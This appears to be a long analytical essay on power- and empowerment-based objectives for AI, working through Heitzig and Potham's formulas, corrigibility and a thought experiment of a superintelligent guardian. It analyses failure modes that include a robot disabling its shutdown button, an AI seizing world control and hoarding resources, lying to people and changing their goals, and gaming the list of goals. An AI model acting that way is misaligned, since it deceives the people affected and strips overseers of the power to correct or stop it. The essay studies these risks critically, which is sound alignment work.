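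The average uses a model of what she would do if she wanted the house, including her habits and mistakes. This largely solves the problem of options that nobody could find, because a realistic model predicts that she will never type the keystrokes that would make her rich.

The axioms for this layer are hard to object to. Capability must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach and 1 exactly when it is already met. In between, it must depend only on how likely each value of $C$ is in the next state, and rise when higher values become more likely. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham call their use of the simplest one a "pragmatic choice".

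The formula counts a goal as achieved as soon as a state meets it, even if that doesn't last. Someone who wants a field to stay empty for ten years gains little from an empty field today. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such goals fit the formula if each state's description includes what happened earlier.

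### When two people want the same field

A commenter on *Freedom Is All We Need* objected that one person's freedom to bring something about is incompatible with another's freedom to prevent it. If Alice could build a house on a field and Bob could keep it empty, a list of each person's options would include both outcomes, even though only one can happen.

Heitzig and Potham deal with this by averaging over what other people might want. Let Alice have two possible goals, building the house and going for a swim, and let Bob's be keeping the field and going for a swim. Either of them can always swim. If they disagree about the field, the local council tosses a coin. When Alice wants the house, there is a 50% chance that Bob doesn't mind, in which case she gets it, and a 50% chance that he objects, in which case she gets it half the time. Ignoring delays, her capability is

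$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Bob's capability for keeping the field is also 0.75. If the council always sided with Alice, her capability would rise to 1 and Bob's would fall to 0.5, because he would keep the field only when she didn't want to build. An AI could remove the conflict and raise both capabilities to 1 by finding Alice another plot she liked as much.

This improves on counting each person's options separately, but the result depends on how many other goals the AI considers. If Bob had 100 equally likely goals and only one of them concerned the field, Alice's capability would be 0.995. The AI would detect almost no conflict, even if Bob had campaigned for the field for years. Averaging is a reasonable measure of how often people's goals conflict in general, but it can miss a conflict that is actually happening.

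### From goals to a person's power

A person's power, $I$, combines her capabilities across all her possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If a person can choose any of $k$ goals and be certain of achieving it, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as her empowerment. The two measures differ when her control is imperfect or when she can influence things that don't matter to any goal.

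Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of the latter. A robot can let a person operate a board of seven switches that serve none of her four possible goals, or it can disable the board and let her pursue the goals. Over three steps, she has 9 bits of empowerment with the board and 3.7 bits when she can pursue her goals. A robot maximising her empowerment would let her operate the board and prevent her from pursuing any of her goals. A robot maximising $I$ would disable the board, because her capability for each goal is 0 with the board and 1 without it.

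How well this measure works depends on the list of goals. If the designers listed every pattern of switches as a possible goal, the board would score highly again. The neutrality axiom requires $I$ to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, so wanting to flip a switch counts as much as wanting to see a doctor. This is the weakest of the axioms, and it brings back the problem of the fifty teaspoons. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score because some goals come in many more variations than others.

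They suggest treating every state in the AI's model as a possible goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the model divides the world into states. Heitzig and Potham had advised against a similar idea in 2025, partly because a more detailed model would change the set of goals.

Another axiom, reliability preference, requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. It is meant to favour real control over gambling. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth nothing:

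$$\log_2\left(4 \times 0.5^2\right)=0$$

The axiom also has a less attractive consequence. If someone has a 50% chance of achieving each of two goals, the AI can raise her power by making one easier and the other harder. Changing the chances to 90% and 10% raises the sum of the squares from 0.5 to 0.82. But if she is equally likely to have either goal, her overall chance of success is still 50%, and if she has the harder one, it falls to 10%.

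Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta = 2$ because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person's power is then $\log_2 k$ if they fully control which of $k$ outcomes occurs, and $-\log_2 k$ if the outcome is drawn at random. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it gives little reason to think that 2 is the right value for people.

### How long a menu should be

Long menus make it harder to find what you want. To represent this, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person facing $k$ options, one of which achieves her goal, picks it with probability

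$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ rises she makes fewer mistakes. Since she might want any of the $k$ options, her power is

$$I=\log_2\left(k\,p^{\zeta}\right)$$

Adding an option increases $k$ but lowers $p$. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{1}{k}=\frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

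With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options on the menu | Chance she gets what she wants | Her power (bits) | Her empowerment (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 91% | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An AI maximising empowerment would make the menu as long as possible, because empowerment assumes she uses it perfectly. Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at 19 options, which is more sensible, but she would then get the wrong thing nearly half the time. For anyone who chooses fairly reliably, not only someone with $\beta = 3$, the best menu gives a success rate of about $1 - 1/\zeta$, which is 50% when $\zeta$ is 2. A 90% success rate would require a $\zeta$ of about 10, and her menu would then have only two options.

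The model also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, but a well-organised list of 100 items can be easier to use than a disorganised list of 20. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary with the situation, so their AI would have a reason to organise disorganised lists.

### Asking again and making promises

Mistakes also explain why the AI would sometimes ask a person to confirm an order. For the person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the 2026 paper recommends one confirmation. The 2025 version recommended two, because its formula left out the delay from the last, successful round of questions.

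The best number of confirmations first rises with her error rate and then falls. By the 2026 formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, the AI should obey at once if she makes mistakes 1% of the time and ask for two confirmations at 20%. At 48% it should ask for only one, because someone so unreliable will often fail to confirm an order that was right. An AI maximising her empowerment would never ask, because empowerment doesn't account for her mistakes.

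The formula also rewards the AI for making its behaviour predictable. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that can do task A or task B, and a person who has two buttons and might want either task. If the robot commits itself to doing A when she presses the left button and B when she presses the right, and she never makes mistakes, she has 1 bit of power. If it does A whatever she presses, she has none. If it responds to the buttons without telling her which is which, she has to guess, and her power is

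$$\log_2\left(2 \times 0.5^2\right)=-1$$

Labelling the buttons is therefore worth 2 bits. Her empowerment would be 1 bit with or without labels, because it measures what she could do if she knew how the buttons worked. If there were more tasks than buttons, the robot would try to assign the buttons so that together they served as many of her potential goals as possible.

This result depends on what the robot assumes the person believes. In the 2025 version, it assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to encourage commitments and "not for realism". The 2026 version needs only the milder assumption that she thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational and the robot always maximises its score, the robot never loses by committing to what it would have done anyway.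 In most situations it gains, because she can plan around the commitment.

### Combining the people

The power of everyone at one moment, $P$, is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the score favours people with little power. At $\xi = 1$ the calculation is simple. Someone with $k$ certain options adds $1/k$ to the sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher score.

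| Options of two people | Total options | Total bits | $P$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 4.00 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 and 2 | 1,002 | 10.97 | 0.997 |

An AI that maximised the total number of options would give two people 8 and 2 options rather than 4 each, and one that maximised total bits would be indifferent. An AI maximising $P$ would give them 4 each. It would even choose 4 each over 1,000 and 2, because no increase in the first person's options can make up for the second having only two.

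The score allows more trade-offs between people who already have many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI could take one option from someone if this gave at least two more to a person with just as many, or at least five more to a person with twice as many.

Three of the axioms largely determine the form of $P$. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, which economists use to compare income distributions, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise $P$, provided that the first doesn't end up weaker than the second. Under the delay axiom, multiplying everyone's capabilities by the same factor must not change which situation ranks higher. Under the third, which Heitzig and Potham call "disempowerment focus", adding an all-powerful person must leave $P$ unchanged.

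The Pigou–Dalton principle is attractive, but power is measured in bits, so a transfer can take more options from one person than it gives to another. Moving one bit from someone with eight options to someone with two takes four options from the first person and gives the second only two. People who care about the total number of options may object to that trade, though many would probably accept it.

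Favouring equal power also doesn't always mean dividing resources equally. If each extra unit of a resource gives about the same number of bits, the AI divides it equally. If half a unit gives much less than half as many bits as a whole unit, the AI may give everything to one person. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a whole unit gives someone 1 bit and half a unit gives only a quarter of a bit. At $\xi = 1$, dividing the unit equally between two people produces a sum of 1.68, while giving it all to one produces 1.5. The AI prefers the lower sum, so it gives the whole unit to one person.

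In the dispute over the field, Alice and Bob each have 0.64 bits if the council tosses a coin. If Alice always gets her way, she has 1 bit and Bob has 0.32. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is −0.36 for the coin toss and −0.38 for siding with Alice. The coin toss scores only slightly higher because, although it is fairer, it makes both people's results less reliable.

### A person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham wanted to stop an AI from taking away someone's last real choice to benefit others. They prove that reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 can't be outweighed by any gains to $k$ other people who have 1 bit each, provided that

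$$k \leq 2^{\xi}-1$$

With $\xi = 2$, this protects one person against three others. Each of the four people starts with 1 bit and contributes $2^{-2}$, or a quarter, so the sum is 1. If one loses her last choice, she alone contributes 1. The other three still contribute something, however powerful they become, so the sum rises above 1 and the score falls.

With $\xi = 1$, the protection holds only when there is one other person. With two others, the AI could raise the score by taking away someone's last choice and giving each of the others more than four options. To protect one person against eight billion others with 1 bit each, $\xi$ would have to be about 33. Someone with two options would then count for more than eight billion times as much as someone with four, so the AI would attend almost exclusively to whoever had the least power.

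The result also applies only when the others already have some choice. Suppose Alice has two options and Bob has one. At $\xi = 2$ the AI could raise the score by leaving Alice with one option and giving Bob four. Heitzig and Potham compare the protection to minimal individual rights, but a right in the usual sense would not disappear when someone else was worse off.

### Adding the future

Long-term power, $L$, combines the value of $P$ now with its value at every later moment:

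$$D = 2^{-\eta P_0} + \gamma_r\,2^{-\eta P_1} + \gamma_r^2\,2^{-\eta P_2} + \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[D^{\rho}\big]$$

Here $P_n$ is the value of $P$ after $n$ steps, $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor, $\eta$ sets how strongly the AI favours steady power over time, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it favours certainty. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, a score of 2 today and 2 tomorrow is better than 3 today and 1 tomorrow, for the same reason that it is better for two people to have four options each than for one to have eight and the other two. The axioms also permit formulas that are neutral about uneven or uncertain power, or that favour it, but Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious ones.

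Heitzig and Potham show how cautious this can make the AI with the example of a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because it gives her another option. But if she has 100 options and the AI uses a discount factor of 0.99, it will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at each step is less than about one in a million.

The formula calculates $P$ for each moment and then combines the moments, so taking turns doesn't affect the result. The AI would be indifferent between Alice having more power than Bob every day and the two of them alternating. Most people would think alternating is fairer. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a version that first calculates each person's power over her lifetime and then combines the results across people. This version can favour taking turns, but they kept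 the original order largely for practical reasons, such as easier calculation.

A more serious difficulty is that every additional moment adds a positive term to the sum and therefore lowers $L$. This follows from the axiom that adding a final moment in which everyone is all-powerful must leave the score unchanged, so adding any less perfect moment must lower it. For example, if one person has eight options at every step forever, with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and the other parameters set to 1, the sum is $0.125 \times 100 = 12.5$ and $L$ is −3.64. If her world instead ends in a state with no options, and the model stops there, the sum is 1 and $L$ is 0, so an AI maximising $L$ would choose to end her world.

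The designers can prevent this by modelling such an ending as a state that continues forever. The sum would then be 100 and $L$ would be −6.64, so the AI would keep her world going. Heitzig and Potham do this in their coma example. But how the AI evaluates extinction then depends on a modelling decision that is easy to overlook.

### Not always taking the best action

The AI doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to

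$$2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term power it expects after the action, in bits. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. The reason for this soft maximisation is that the formula will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and an AI that pursued it without restraint might sacrifice them.

This may reduce the damage from a faulty score, but the AI will sometimes choose lower-scoring actions. If one action scores highest and 1,000 others each score one bit lower, the AI picks one of the lower-scoring actions 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot in one of their examples would have some chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world. They suggest that the AI should plan as though it will make more mistakes than it does.

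The score could also serve as a limit. The AI would do what its user asked unless it expected this to reduce people's long-term power below its present level. The limit would protect people other than the user. This is less ambitious than maximising the score, but one formula would not have to specify everything that an AI should do.

### A key and a locked door

In a small computer simulation in the 2025 paper, a person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that she can't open. A robot can fetch a key and unlock the door, but doesn't know where she wants to go. Its objective treats every open square as one of her possible goals, with $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$.

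In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the person's way. It learned these steps without a separate reward for any of them, because each one helped bring more squares within her reach.

This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without anyone specifying the person's goal. However, the designers did specify that her goals were places on the grid, and Heitzig and Potham did not compare the robot with one that simply maximised the number of squares she could reach. The simulation also included only one person, so it didn't test the formula for combining people's power into one score. The conclusions about fairness come from the mathematics alone.

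### Who is in the sum

Heitzig and Potham expect that, as in other theories of welfare, difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human will arise when the AI's decisions affect very large groups. The formula makes these difficulties hard to avoid, because adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it.

Two people with four options each have a $P$ of 1. If a third person is born with four options, $P$ falls to 0.42, although nobody has lost any options. With $\xi = 1$, each doubling of the population lowers $P$ by one bit unless everyone's options double too. An AI that could influence the birth rate would have a reason to keep the population small.

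Deaths cause the opposite problem. If one of the two people dies and the AI removes her from the sum, $P$ rises from 1 to 2. If she stays in the sum as someone with only one possible outcome, $P$ falls to −0.32. The AI therefore needs to keep the dead in the sum, or it will gain from killing people. If it treated the unborn the same way, births would raise $P$ instead of lowering it. The third person's birth would have raised $P$ by a full bit if she had been in the sum from the start with only one possible outcome. But somebody would have to decide which of the countless people who might be born belong in the sum.

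A plain sum of everyone's power has the opposite bias, because each new agent with more than one option adds to it. An AI could increase the total by creating billions of simple agents with two options each, even if this left existing people with fewer options than before. *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes adjusting the sum for population size, but notes that the AI might then encourage a birth only if it expected the child to feel freer than average. Using the average instead would give the AI little reason to cure a sick person with a low freedom score, since her death would raise the average.

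Heitzig and Potham include only humans, whereas the proposal to maximise everyone's opportunities covers all agents. Including animals would change the AI's priorities dramatically. Take a hen with two options and a person with 1,000. At $\xi = 1$ they contribute $1/2$ and $1/1{,}000$ to the sum. The AI could raise the score by giving the hen a third option and cutting the person's options to six:

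$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{6}=0.500<\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{1{,}000}=0.501$$

One could give the hen a smaller weight or list more possible goals for her, but the axioms offer no guidance on either. They require the AI to treat everyone in the sum alike, which is a good principle for humans but much harder to apply to agents whose possible goals differ so much in number and kind.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could also score the power of groups to achieve collective goals. This would account for things that a trade union can do and its members can't do alone, but it could count a person many times if she belonged to many groups.

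Other powerful AI systems are easy to include, since the formula gives a very powerful agent almost no weight. Weak ones are more troublesome, because a program that could choose between two settings would contribute as much to the sum as a person who had only two options in life. Leaving out every AI avoids this problem, but then the AI's own power doesn't count against the score, however large it becomes.

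### Relying on a model of people

Even if everyone agreed on whom to include, the AI could only estimate people's power by predicting how they would pursue goals they may not have. Heitzig and Potham propose a model in which people act partly from habit and partly by comparing the likely results of their actions. The model also includes what people expect others to do. Drivers who expect others to keep to the right will usually do so themselves, so the AI has a reason to drive on the right too. The AI might also gain by giving people false expectations of one another.

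Errors in the model can make apparently helpful actions harmful. In the menu example, suppose the AI takes $\beta$ to be 4 when it is 3. It will offer 54 options instead of 19, expecting the person to get what she wants 51% of the time and to have 3.8 bits of power. She will actually succeed 27% of the time and have about 2 bits, which is less than the shorter menu would have given her.

In this case, observing her choices would reveal the mistake. Predictions about goals that people rarely or never pursue are much harder to check. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of people or of their possible goals. For example, a model that overestimated how well people coped with bureaucracy could give them a high score for rights they would never manage to use.

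Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that their proofs about a modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They don't claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own, and they add that an AI maximising capability can game the choice of goals. If the AI could influence the list of goals, for instance, it could add 1,000 trivial ones that everyone can already achieve. Someone who previously had two options would gain about nine bits of power without being able to do anything new.

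## A superintelligence that guards everyone's options

Heitzig and Potham's robot helped one person through a locked door. *Optimizing for Agency?* describes a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that looks after the options of every intelligent creature in the world. The story begins after the AI has taken over the world and assumes that it sincerely pursues the objective its designers chose. This makes the story a useful test of that objective, because anything that goes wrong results from the objective itself.

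### Life under the guardian

Everyone in this world has a domain of agency, which extends until it meets someone else's. If you're hungry, you ask for a burrito and a drone brings one. If you walk across a field and decide to put a house there, construction robots start building. If somebody else wants the field to stay a field, the AI has you both negotiate, without manipulating either of you. You might agree to build elsewhere, or to give them some of the land.

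*Optimizing for Agency?* predicts that both people will keep their agency intact. That is plausible if another field would do just as well. But if you want this field for its view, and the other person scattered her parents' ashes there, one of you will lose, and which one depends on how the AI measures agency.

Nobody can kill or injure anyone unless both consent, and even fish are practically immortal. The AI would therefore have to stop herons from catching fish and feed the birds something else. People might be unable to sleep or die, since both reduce their options. But the author notes that forbidding sleep or death also takes away an option, and hopes that people could give up agency voluntarily.

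What the AI would allow depends on how far ahead it looks. Falling asleep removes nearly all of a person's options for the next hour, but staying awake would leave her with fewer over the next week. A far-sighted AI would let her sleep, while looking for a way to remove her need for it. It would still stop someone who wants to die, because death ends her options permanently.

The AI may also intervene if it judges that someone has lost her agency to an addiction, even though the proposal aims to leave people free to alter their own minds. The AI would have to decide whether someone who plays chess for ten hours a day is addicted or just loves chess.

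The AI might also move everyone into simulations, where it could control every detail and give each person a world of her own. The author hopes that people could leave whenever they liked. Suppose someone can choose between 1,000 simulated worlds and the exit. Removing the exit would cost her only

$$\log_2 1{,}001 - \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}$$

If she left permanently for a life with 30 options, she would lose five bits. An AI maximising her empowerment would lock the door, for the same reason the landing copilot hovered. If she could always come back, as the author also suggests, she would lose very little by leaving and the AI would have no reason to stop her.

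Measured by their number of options, people in this world are freer than anyone has ever been, but the AI sets the boundaries between them, decides which of their wishes are addictions and controls access to the simulation. The author thinks the result might be weird but hopefully not as bad as extinction, which is a low standard. An AI could also come to control people in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

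### Gathering power in order to give it away

An AI can't build houses without resources, so it has a reason to acquire them before it helps anyone. Cannell accepts this, and adds that early on the AI would probably do best to invest in improving itself. A comment under *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* (2023), apparently also by Cannell, states more generally that all agents that care about the distant future as much as the present have the same best plan, which is to "take control of the universe".

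A helpful AI and a selfish one would therefore look alike at first. Cannell suggests that they might differ over uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. A helpful AI would probably support it and a selfish one probably wouldn't, but by then people might be unable to do anything about a selfish one.

How long a helpful AI would wait depends on how it counts. Suppose that its resources would give people 10 bits of power if it handed them over today. The resources double every year while the AI keeps them, and stop growing when it lets go. People get nothing from them in the meantime. If the AI waits $T$ years, people have $10 + T$ bits from then on, so it chooses $T$ to maximise

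$$\beta^T\,(10 + T)$$

where $\beta$ is its yearly discount factor. With $\beta$ at 0.95, it does best to wait nine or ten years. With $\beta$ at 0.99, it waits 89 or 90. If it counted options instead of bits, it would maximise $(2\beta)^T$, which keeps growing, so it would never hand over anything.

Heitzig and Potham's score largely removes this delay. With the simplest parameters, a person with $k$ options adds $1/k$ at each step to a sum that the AI tries to keep small. If she has only one option while she waits, each year of waiting adds about 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving her 1,024 options today would bring the sum for her entire future to about 0.1. Waiting could reduce the sum by at most that 0.1, so even one year of waiting would add about ten times as much as it could ever remove.

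Handing power over early doesn't stop the AI from getting further ahead. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI could do research, tell people everything it found and still gain more power than they did, because only the AI could understand some of the findings. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem, as long as people gain power too.

The best reply to the worry about gathering power is that a helpful AI would eventually give it all away. Cannell thinks the AI might realise that people could use its computers better than it could, hand the computers over and have no further reason to exist. That would be a good outcome, but the guardian in the thought experiment couldn't give up its power. To stop people from harming each other, it has to remain stronger than any group that might try, so although it can give people burritos and houses, it can't give them the power to resist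 it.

### Who can switch it off

An AI can't protect anyone's options while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. Heitzig and Potham analyse this with a robot that has two buttons, one that pauses it until a person presses the button again and one that destroys it. The robot can disable either button. Each working button gives the person one more bit of power, because she can choose whether to press it, but she has less power in the rest of her life while the robot is off or destroyed and can't help her. The robot assumes she will press each working button with a fixed probability.

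They conclude in Proposition 10 that, for most settings, the robot will disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button working unless it expects her to press the buttons too often, or unless its help makes too much difference to her.

To see why, suppose that she has 32 options with the robot's help and 8 without it. A working pause button doubles these to 64 and 16. Let $p$ be the share of the time that the robot expects to spend paused. Ignoring discounting, it compares

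$$\text{no button: } \frac{1}{32} \qquad\qquad \text{working button: } \frac{1-p}{64} + \frac{p}{16}$$

A smaller number is better, so the robot leaves the button working if $p$ is less than 1/3. If its help multiplied her options by $R$ instead of 4, the limit would be $1/(R-1)$.

The destroy button is riskier from the robot's point of view because she can press it only once, and a small chance at every step adds up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limits are roughly as follows. The last column assumes she never uses the pause button.

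| The robot multiplies her options by | Pause button works if the share of time paused is below | Destroy button works if the chance of her pressing it at each step is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | 1 in 600 |
| 4 | 34% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10 | 11% | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 |

In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the robot raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, which multiplies her options by about 1,000. The robot leaves the pause button working if she presses it less than about one time in eleven. But their calculation uses the number of bits where their definition of long-term power requires the number of options. Using the number of options, with $\xi$ and $\eta$ set to 1, gives a stricter limit of about one time in 1,000, as in the last row of the table. Their general conclusion still holds, but the more useful the robot is, the less it will let people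 pause it.

One can defend the robot by comparing it to a life-support machine, which nobody would fit with a self-destruct button because a visitor might press it by accident. This is a fair reply if the robot helps people. But the calculation assumes that it does, and people would need the destroy button most if the robot were harming them without realising it.

To remedy this, Heitzig and Potham suggest in an appendix that the robot plan as though it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that minimises people's power. Suppose the person with 32 options has no pause button, and the robot expects her to press the destroy button 1% of the time. If the robot turns hostile, she destroys it at once and keeps 8 options if the button works, but has one option forever if it doesn't. The robot will now leave the button working if it puts its chance of turning hostile above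 about 1 in 2,300 per step.

This is a considerable improvement, since even a small amount of self-doubt makes the robot accept a large risk of accidental destruction. But the designers have to choose how much self-doubt to build in. They also need a button that a hostile robot can't disable, which no scoring rule can provide.

### Changing what people believe

An AI could also raise some measures of people's options by lying to them. For example, someone might be in a room with a closed door and a lever that does nothing. If the AI measures the options she believes she has, it can raise her score by telling her the lever opens the door. She will find out when she pulls it, and may then stop trusting the AI. An AI that expects to deal with her for years therefore has some reason to be honest, but only about things she can check.

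A better solution is to measure what she can actually do. The useless lever then adds nothing to her score, and believing that it works may lower her score by wasting her time.

Lies about other people are a harder problem, because they can increase what people can actually do. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make people's goals harder to achieve. Suppose it takes two villagers to repair a bridge, and each stays home because she expects the other to do the same. The AI tells each that the other has already set out. Both go, and the repaired bridge gives the whole village more options.

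Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model predicts. In the village there would be no gap, because believing the lie made it true. The penalty would work better against lies that remain false, such as telling a shopkeeper that nobody steals when many people do.

Most people would probably forgive the lie about the bridge. But an AI that looked after everyone's options would have many opportunities to tell similar lies, and the villagers would be cooperating because the AI had controlled what they knew.

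### Changing what people want

Steven Byrnes's example of the AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone to want more power raises a different problem, because her beliefs could all be true. A measure that averages over every possible goal doesn't depend on which goals she has, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid changing them. Cannell replied that a capable AI would do better to spend Monday gathering resources for her.

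That reply protects her only while changing her mind is the less efficient method. Cannell describes using "clever words" to steer people towards greater power as an easy early gain, and he trusts that any later changes to people's minds would be in their long-term interest. Such changes may serve her interest in having power, but she might also have wanted to remain someone who doesn't care much about it.

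*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* warns of an AI that removes every practical difference between you and the most far-sighted version of you. Such an AI might not let you live as a hermit in the mountains. The author would rather have an AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe, over its entire past and future. Because it is hard to tell what adds to diversity in the long run, the AI would have to tolerate choices that look poor. It might therefore allow hermits, but it would still decide which ways of life were worth having for the sake of diversity.

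In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, JenniferRM proposed a simpler rule, "never without my permission". The AI would notice that someone was trying to gain power, suggest something that might help and ask whether she would like to try it. This rules out brainwashing, even if brainwashing would be efficient. The rule works less well for persuasion, because the AI has to say something to ask permission, and a superintelligence might be able to phrase any request so that people agreed. It also doesn't settle the dispute over the field, where each person could withhold permission from the other.

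### Options that exist by permission

Even if the AI never lies to people or alters their minds, they keep their options only as long as it lets them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free only if nobody else has the power to interfere with her choices at will. A slave whose kind owner lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the owner could change his mind. By this standard, people under the guardian are unfree however many options they have. You get your house because the AI approves of it, and if it stopped approving, you could do nothing about it.

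The natural reply is that the AI has no whims, because its objective determines what it does, much as the law is supposed to determine what a judge does. Pettit doesn't count all interference as domination, and thinks people can remain free under laws they jointly control. So an AI bound by a public rule might seem closer to a legal system than to a slave owner.

This is a good answer to the fear that the AI will change its mind. But while a fixed objective may make the AI predictable, it doesn't put people in charge of it. People control laws by challenging them in court and voting out those who made them, and nobody in the thought experiment can do anything similar to the AI. Its objective also leaves a lot undecided, such as where one person's domain ends and another's begins.

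The usual measures of options miss this kind of dependence. Heitzig and Potham calculate what a person can achieve given what the robot will probably do, so an option that it could withdraw tomorrow counts in full if it probably won't. Their suggestion that the robot should allow for its own breakdown corrects part of this. Compare two plans:

| Plan | Options while the AI works | Options if it breaks down |
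|---|---:|---:|
| Drones deliver everything | 1,000 | 4 |
| The AI also teaches people to cook and build | 100 | 50 |

An AI that assumes it will always work chooses the drones. If it expects to be out of order more than about 4% of the time, it chooses to teach people instead. This calculation again uses the measure in which $k$ options count as $1/k$.

This treats dependence as a risk, but Pettit considers it a loss of freedom even if nothing ever goes wrong. A measure closer to his view would count only the options that people would keep if the AI turned against them. Under the guardian, everyone would score close to the minimum, because the AI could take away almost all their options. It could raise their scores only by making itself weak enough for people to stop it, and then it could no longer guarantee that people wouldn't harm each other.

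### Limits in place of a target

Soft maximisation can make the AI less controlling by having it maximise less, but this helps only when the differences between actions' scores are small. When $\beta_r$ is 5, each extra bit makes an action 32 times as likely. If taking control of the world scores ten bits higher than cooperating with people, the AI is $2^{50}$ times, or about a quadrillion times, as likely to take control as to cooperate.

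Using the score as a limit on what the AI may do for its user changes more. Heitzig and Potham propose permitting an action in state $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \leq \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The left side is the expected sum for the future after the action, and the right side is what the sum would be if people's power stayed at today's level forever. For one person with 50 options, a discount factor of 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the right side is 2. An action that leaves her with 40 options from then on makes the left side 2.5, so the AI isn't allowed to take it. An action that gives her 100 options makes the left side 1, so it is allowed, and the AI doesn't need to search for one that would give her a million.

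This limit can still require the AI to intervene, even though it sounds much more modest than making the AI a guardian. If a storm is about to reduce the person's options from 50 to 40, the AI would break the rule by doing nothing. If a town votes to close its roads to cars, and this would leave its residents with fewer options, the AI has to prevent the closure. Heitzig and Potham warn that sometimes no available action will satisfy the rule.

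Impact measures avoid most of this by penalising an AI for how far its actions move the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The town could then close its roads, because it would have done so anyway. Heitzig and Potham note that two well-known measures of this kind are based on what the AI's actions rule out from the AI's own perspective, rather than on what people can do. A designer could apply the same baseline to people's power, forbidding the AI from leaving them with less than they would have had without its action.

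An AI with this limit would no longer be a guardian. If nobody asked it to help, it could watch one person attack another without intervening. This is a serious drawback, but it may be unavoidable if people are to run their own affairs. The baseline also becomes less clear once people depend on the AI. If it has run a hospital for ten years, stopping work would harm the patients more than almost anything else it could do.

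### Counting the power to correct the AI

A more radical approach has the AI protect one kind of option above all others. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower designated people, called its principals, to guide, correct and control it. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI with this objective would have a reason to maintain the mechanism that lets its principals destroy it.

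Max Harms thinks corrigibility has to be an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that an AI with another main goal, such as curing cancer, would have reasons to resist correction, because correction might get in the way of the cure. The robot with two buttons, whose main goal is to increase people's power in general, resists correction for this kind of reason. It disables the destroy button because its help adds more to its score than the person's ability to destroy it.

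Cannell replies that corrigibility is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective, so an AI that truly empowers people doesn't need it. This is correct in principle, but designers would have to be certain they had the right objective, and so far every measure of people's options has turned out to reward something nobody wanted.

Harms has also tried to define power mathematically. He imagines a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her power is how much better her dinner is, by her own tastes, when she orders according to those tastes than when she orders according to randomly chosen ones:

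| Servants | Value when she follows her tastes | Value when she follows random tastes | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bring what she ordered 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 |
| Always bring what she ordered | 70 | 13.3 | 57 |
| Ignore her order and read her tastes from her body language | – | – | 0 |

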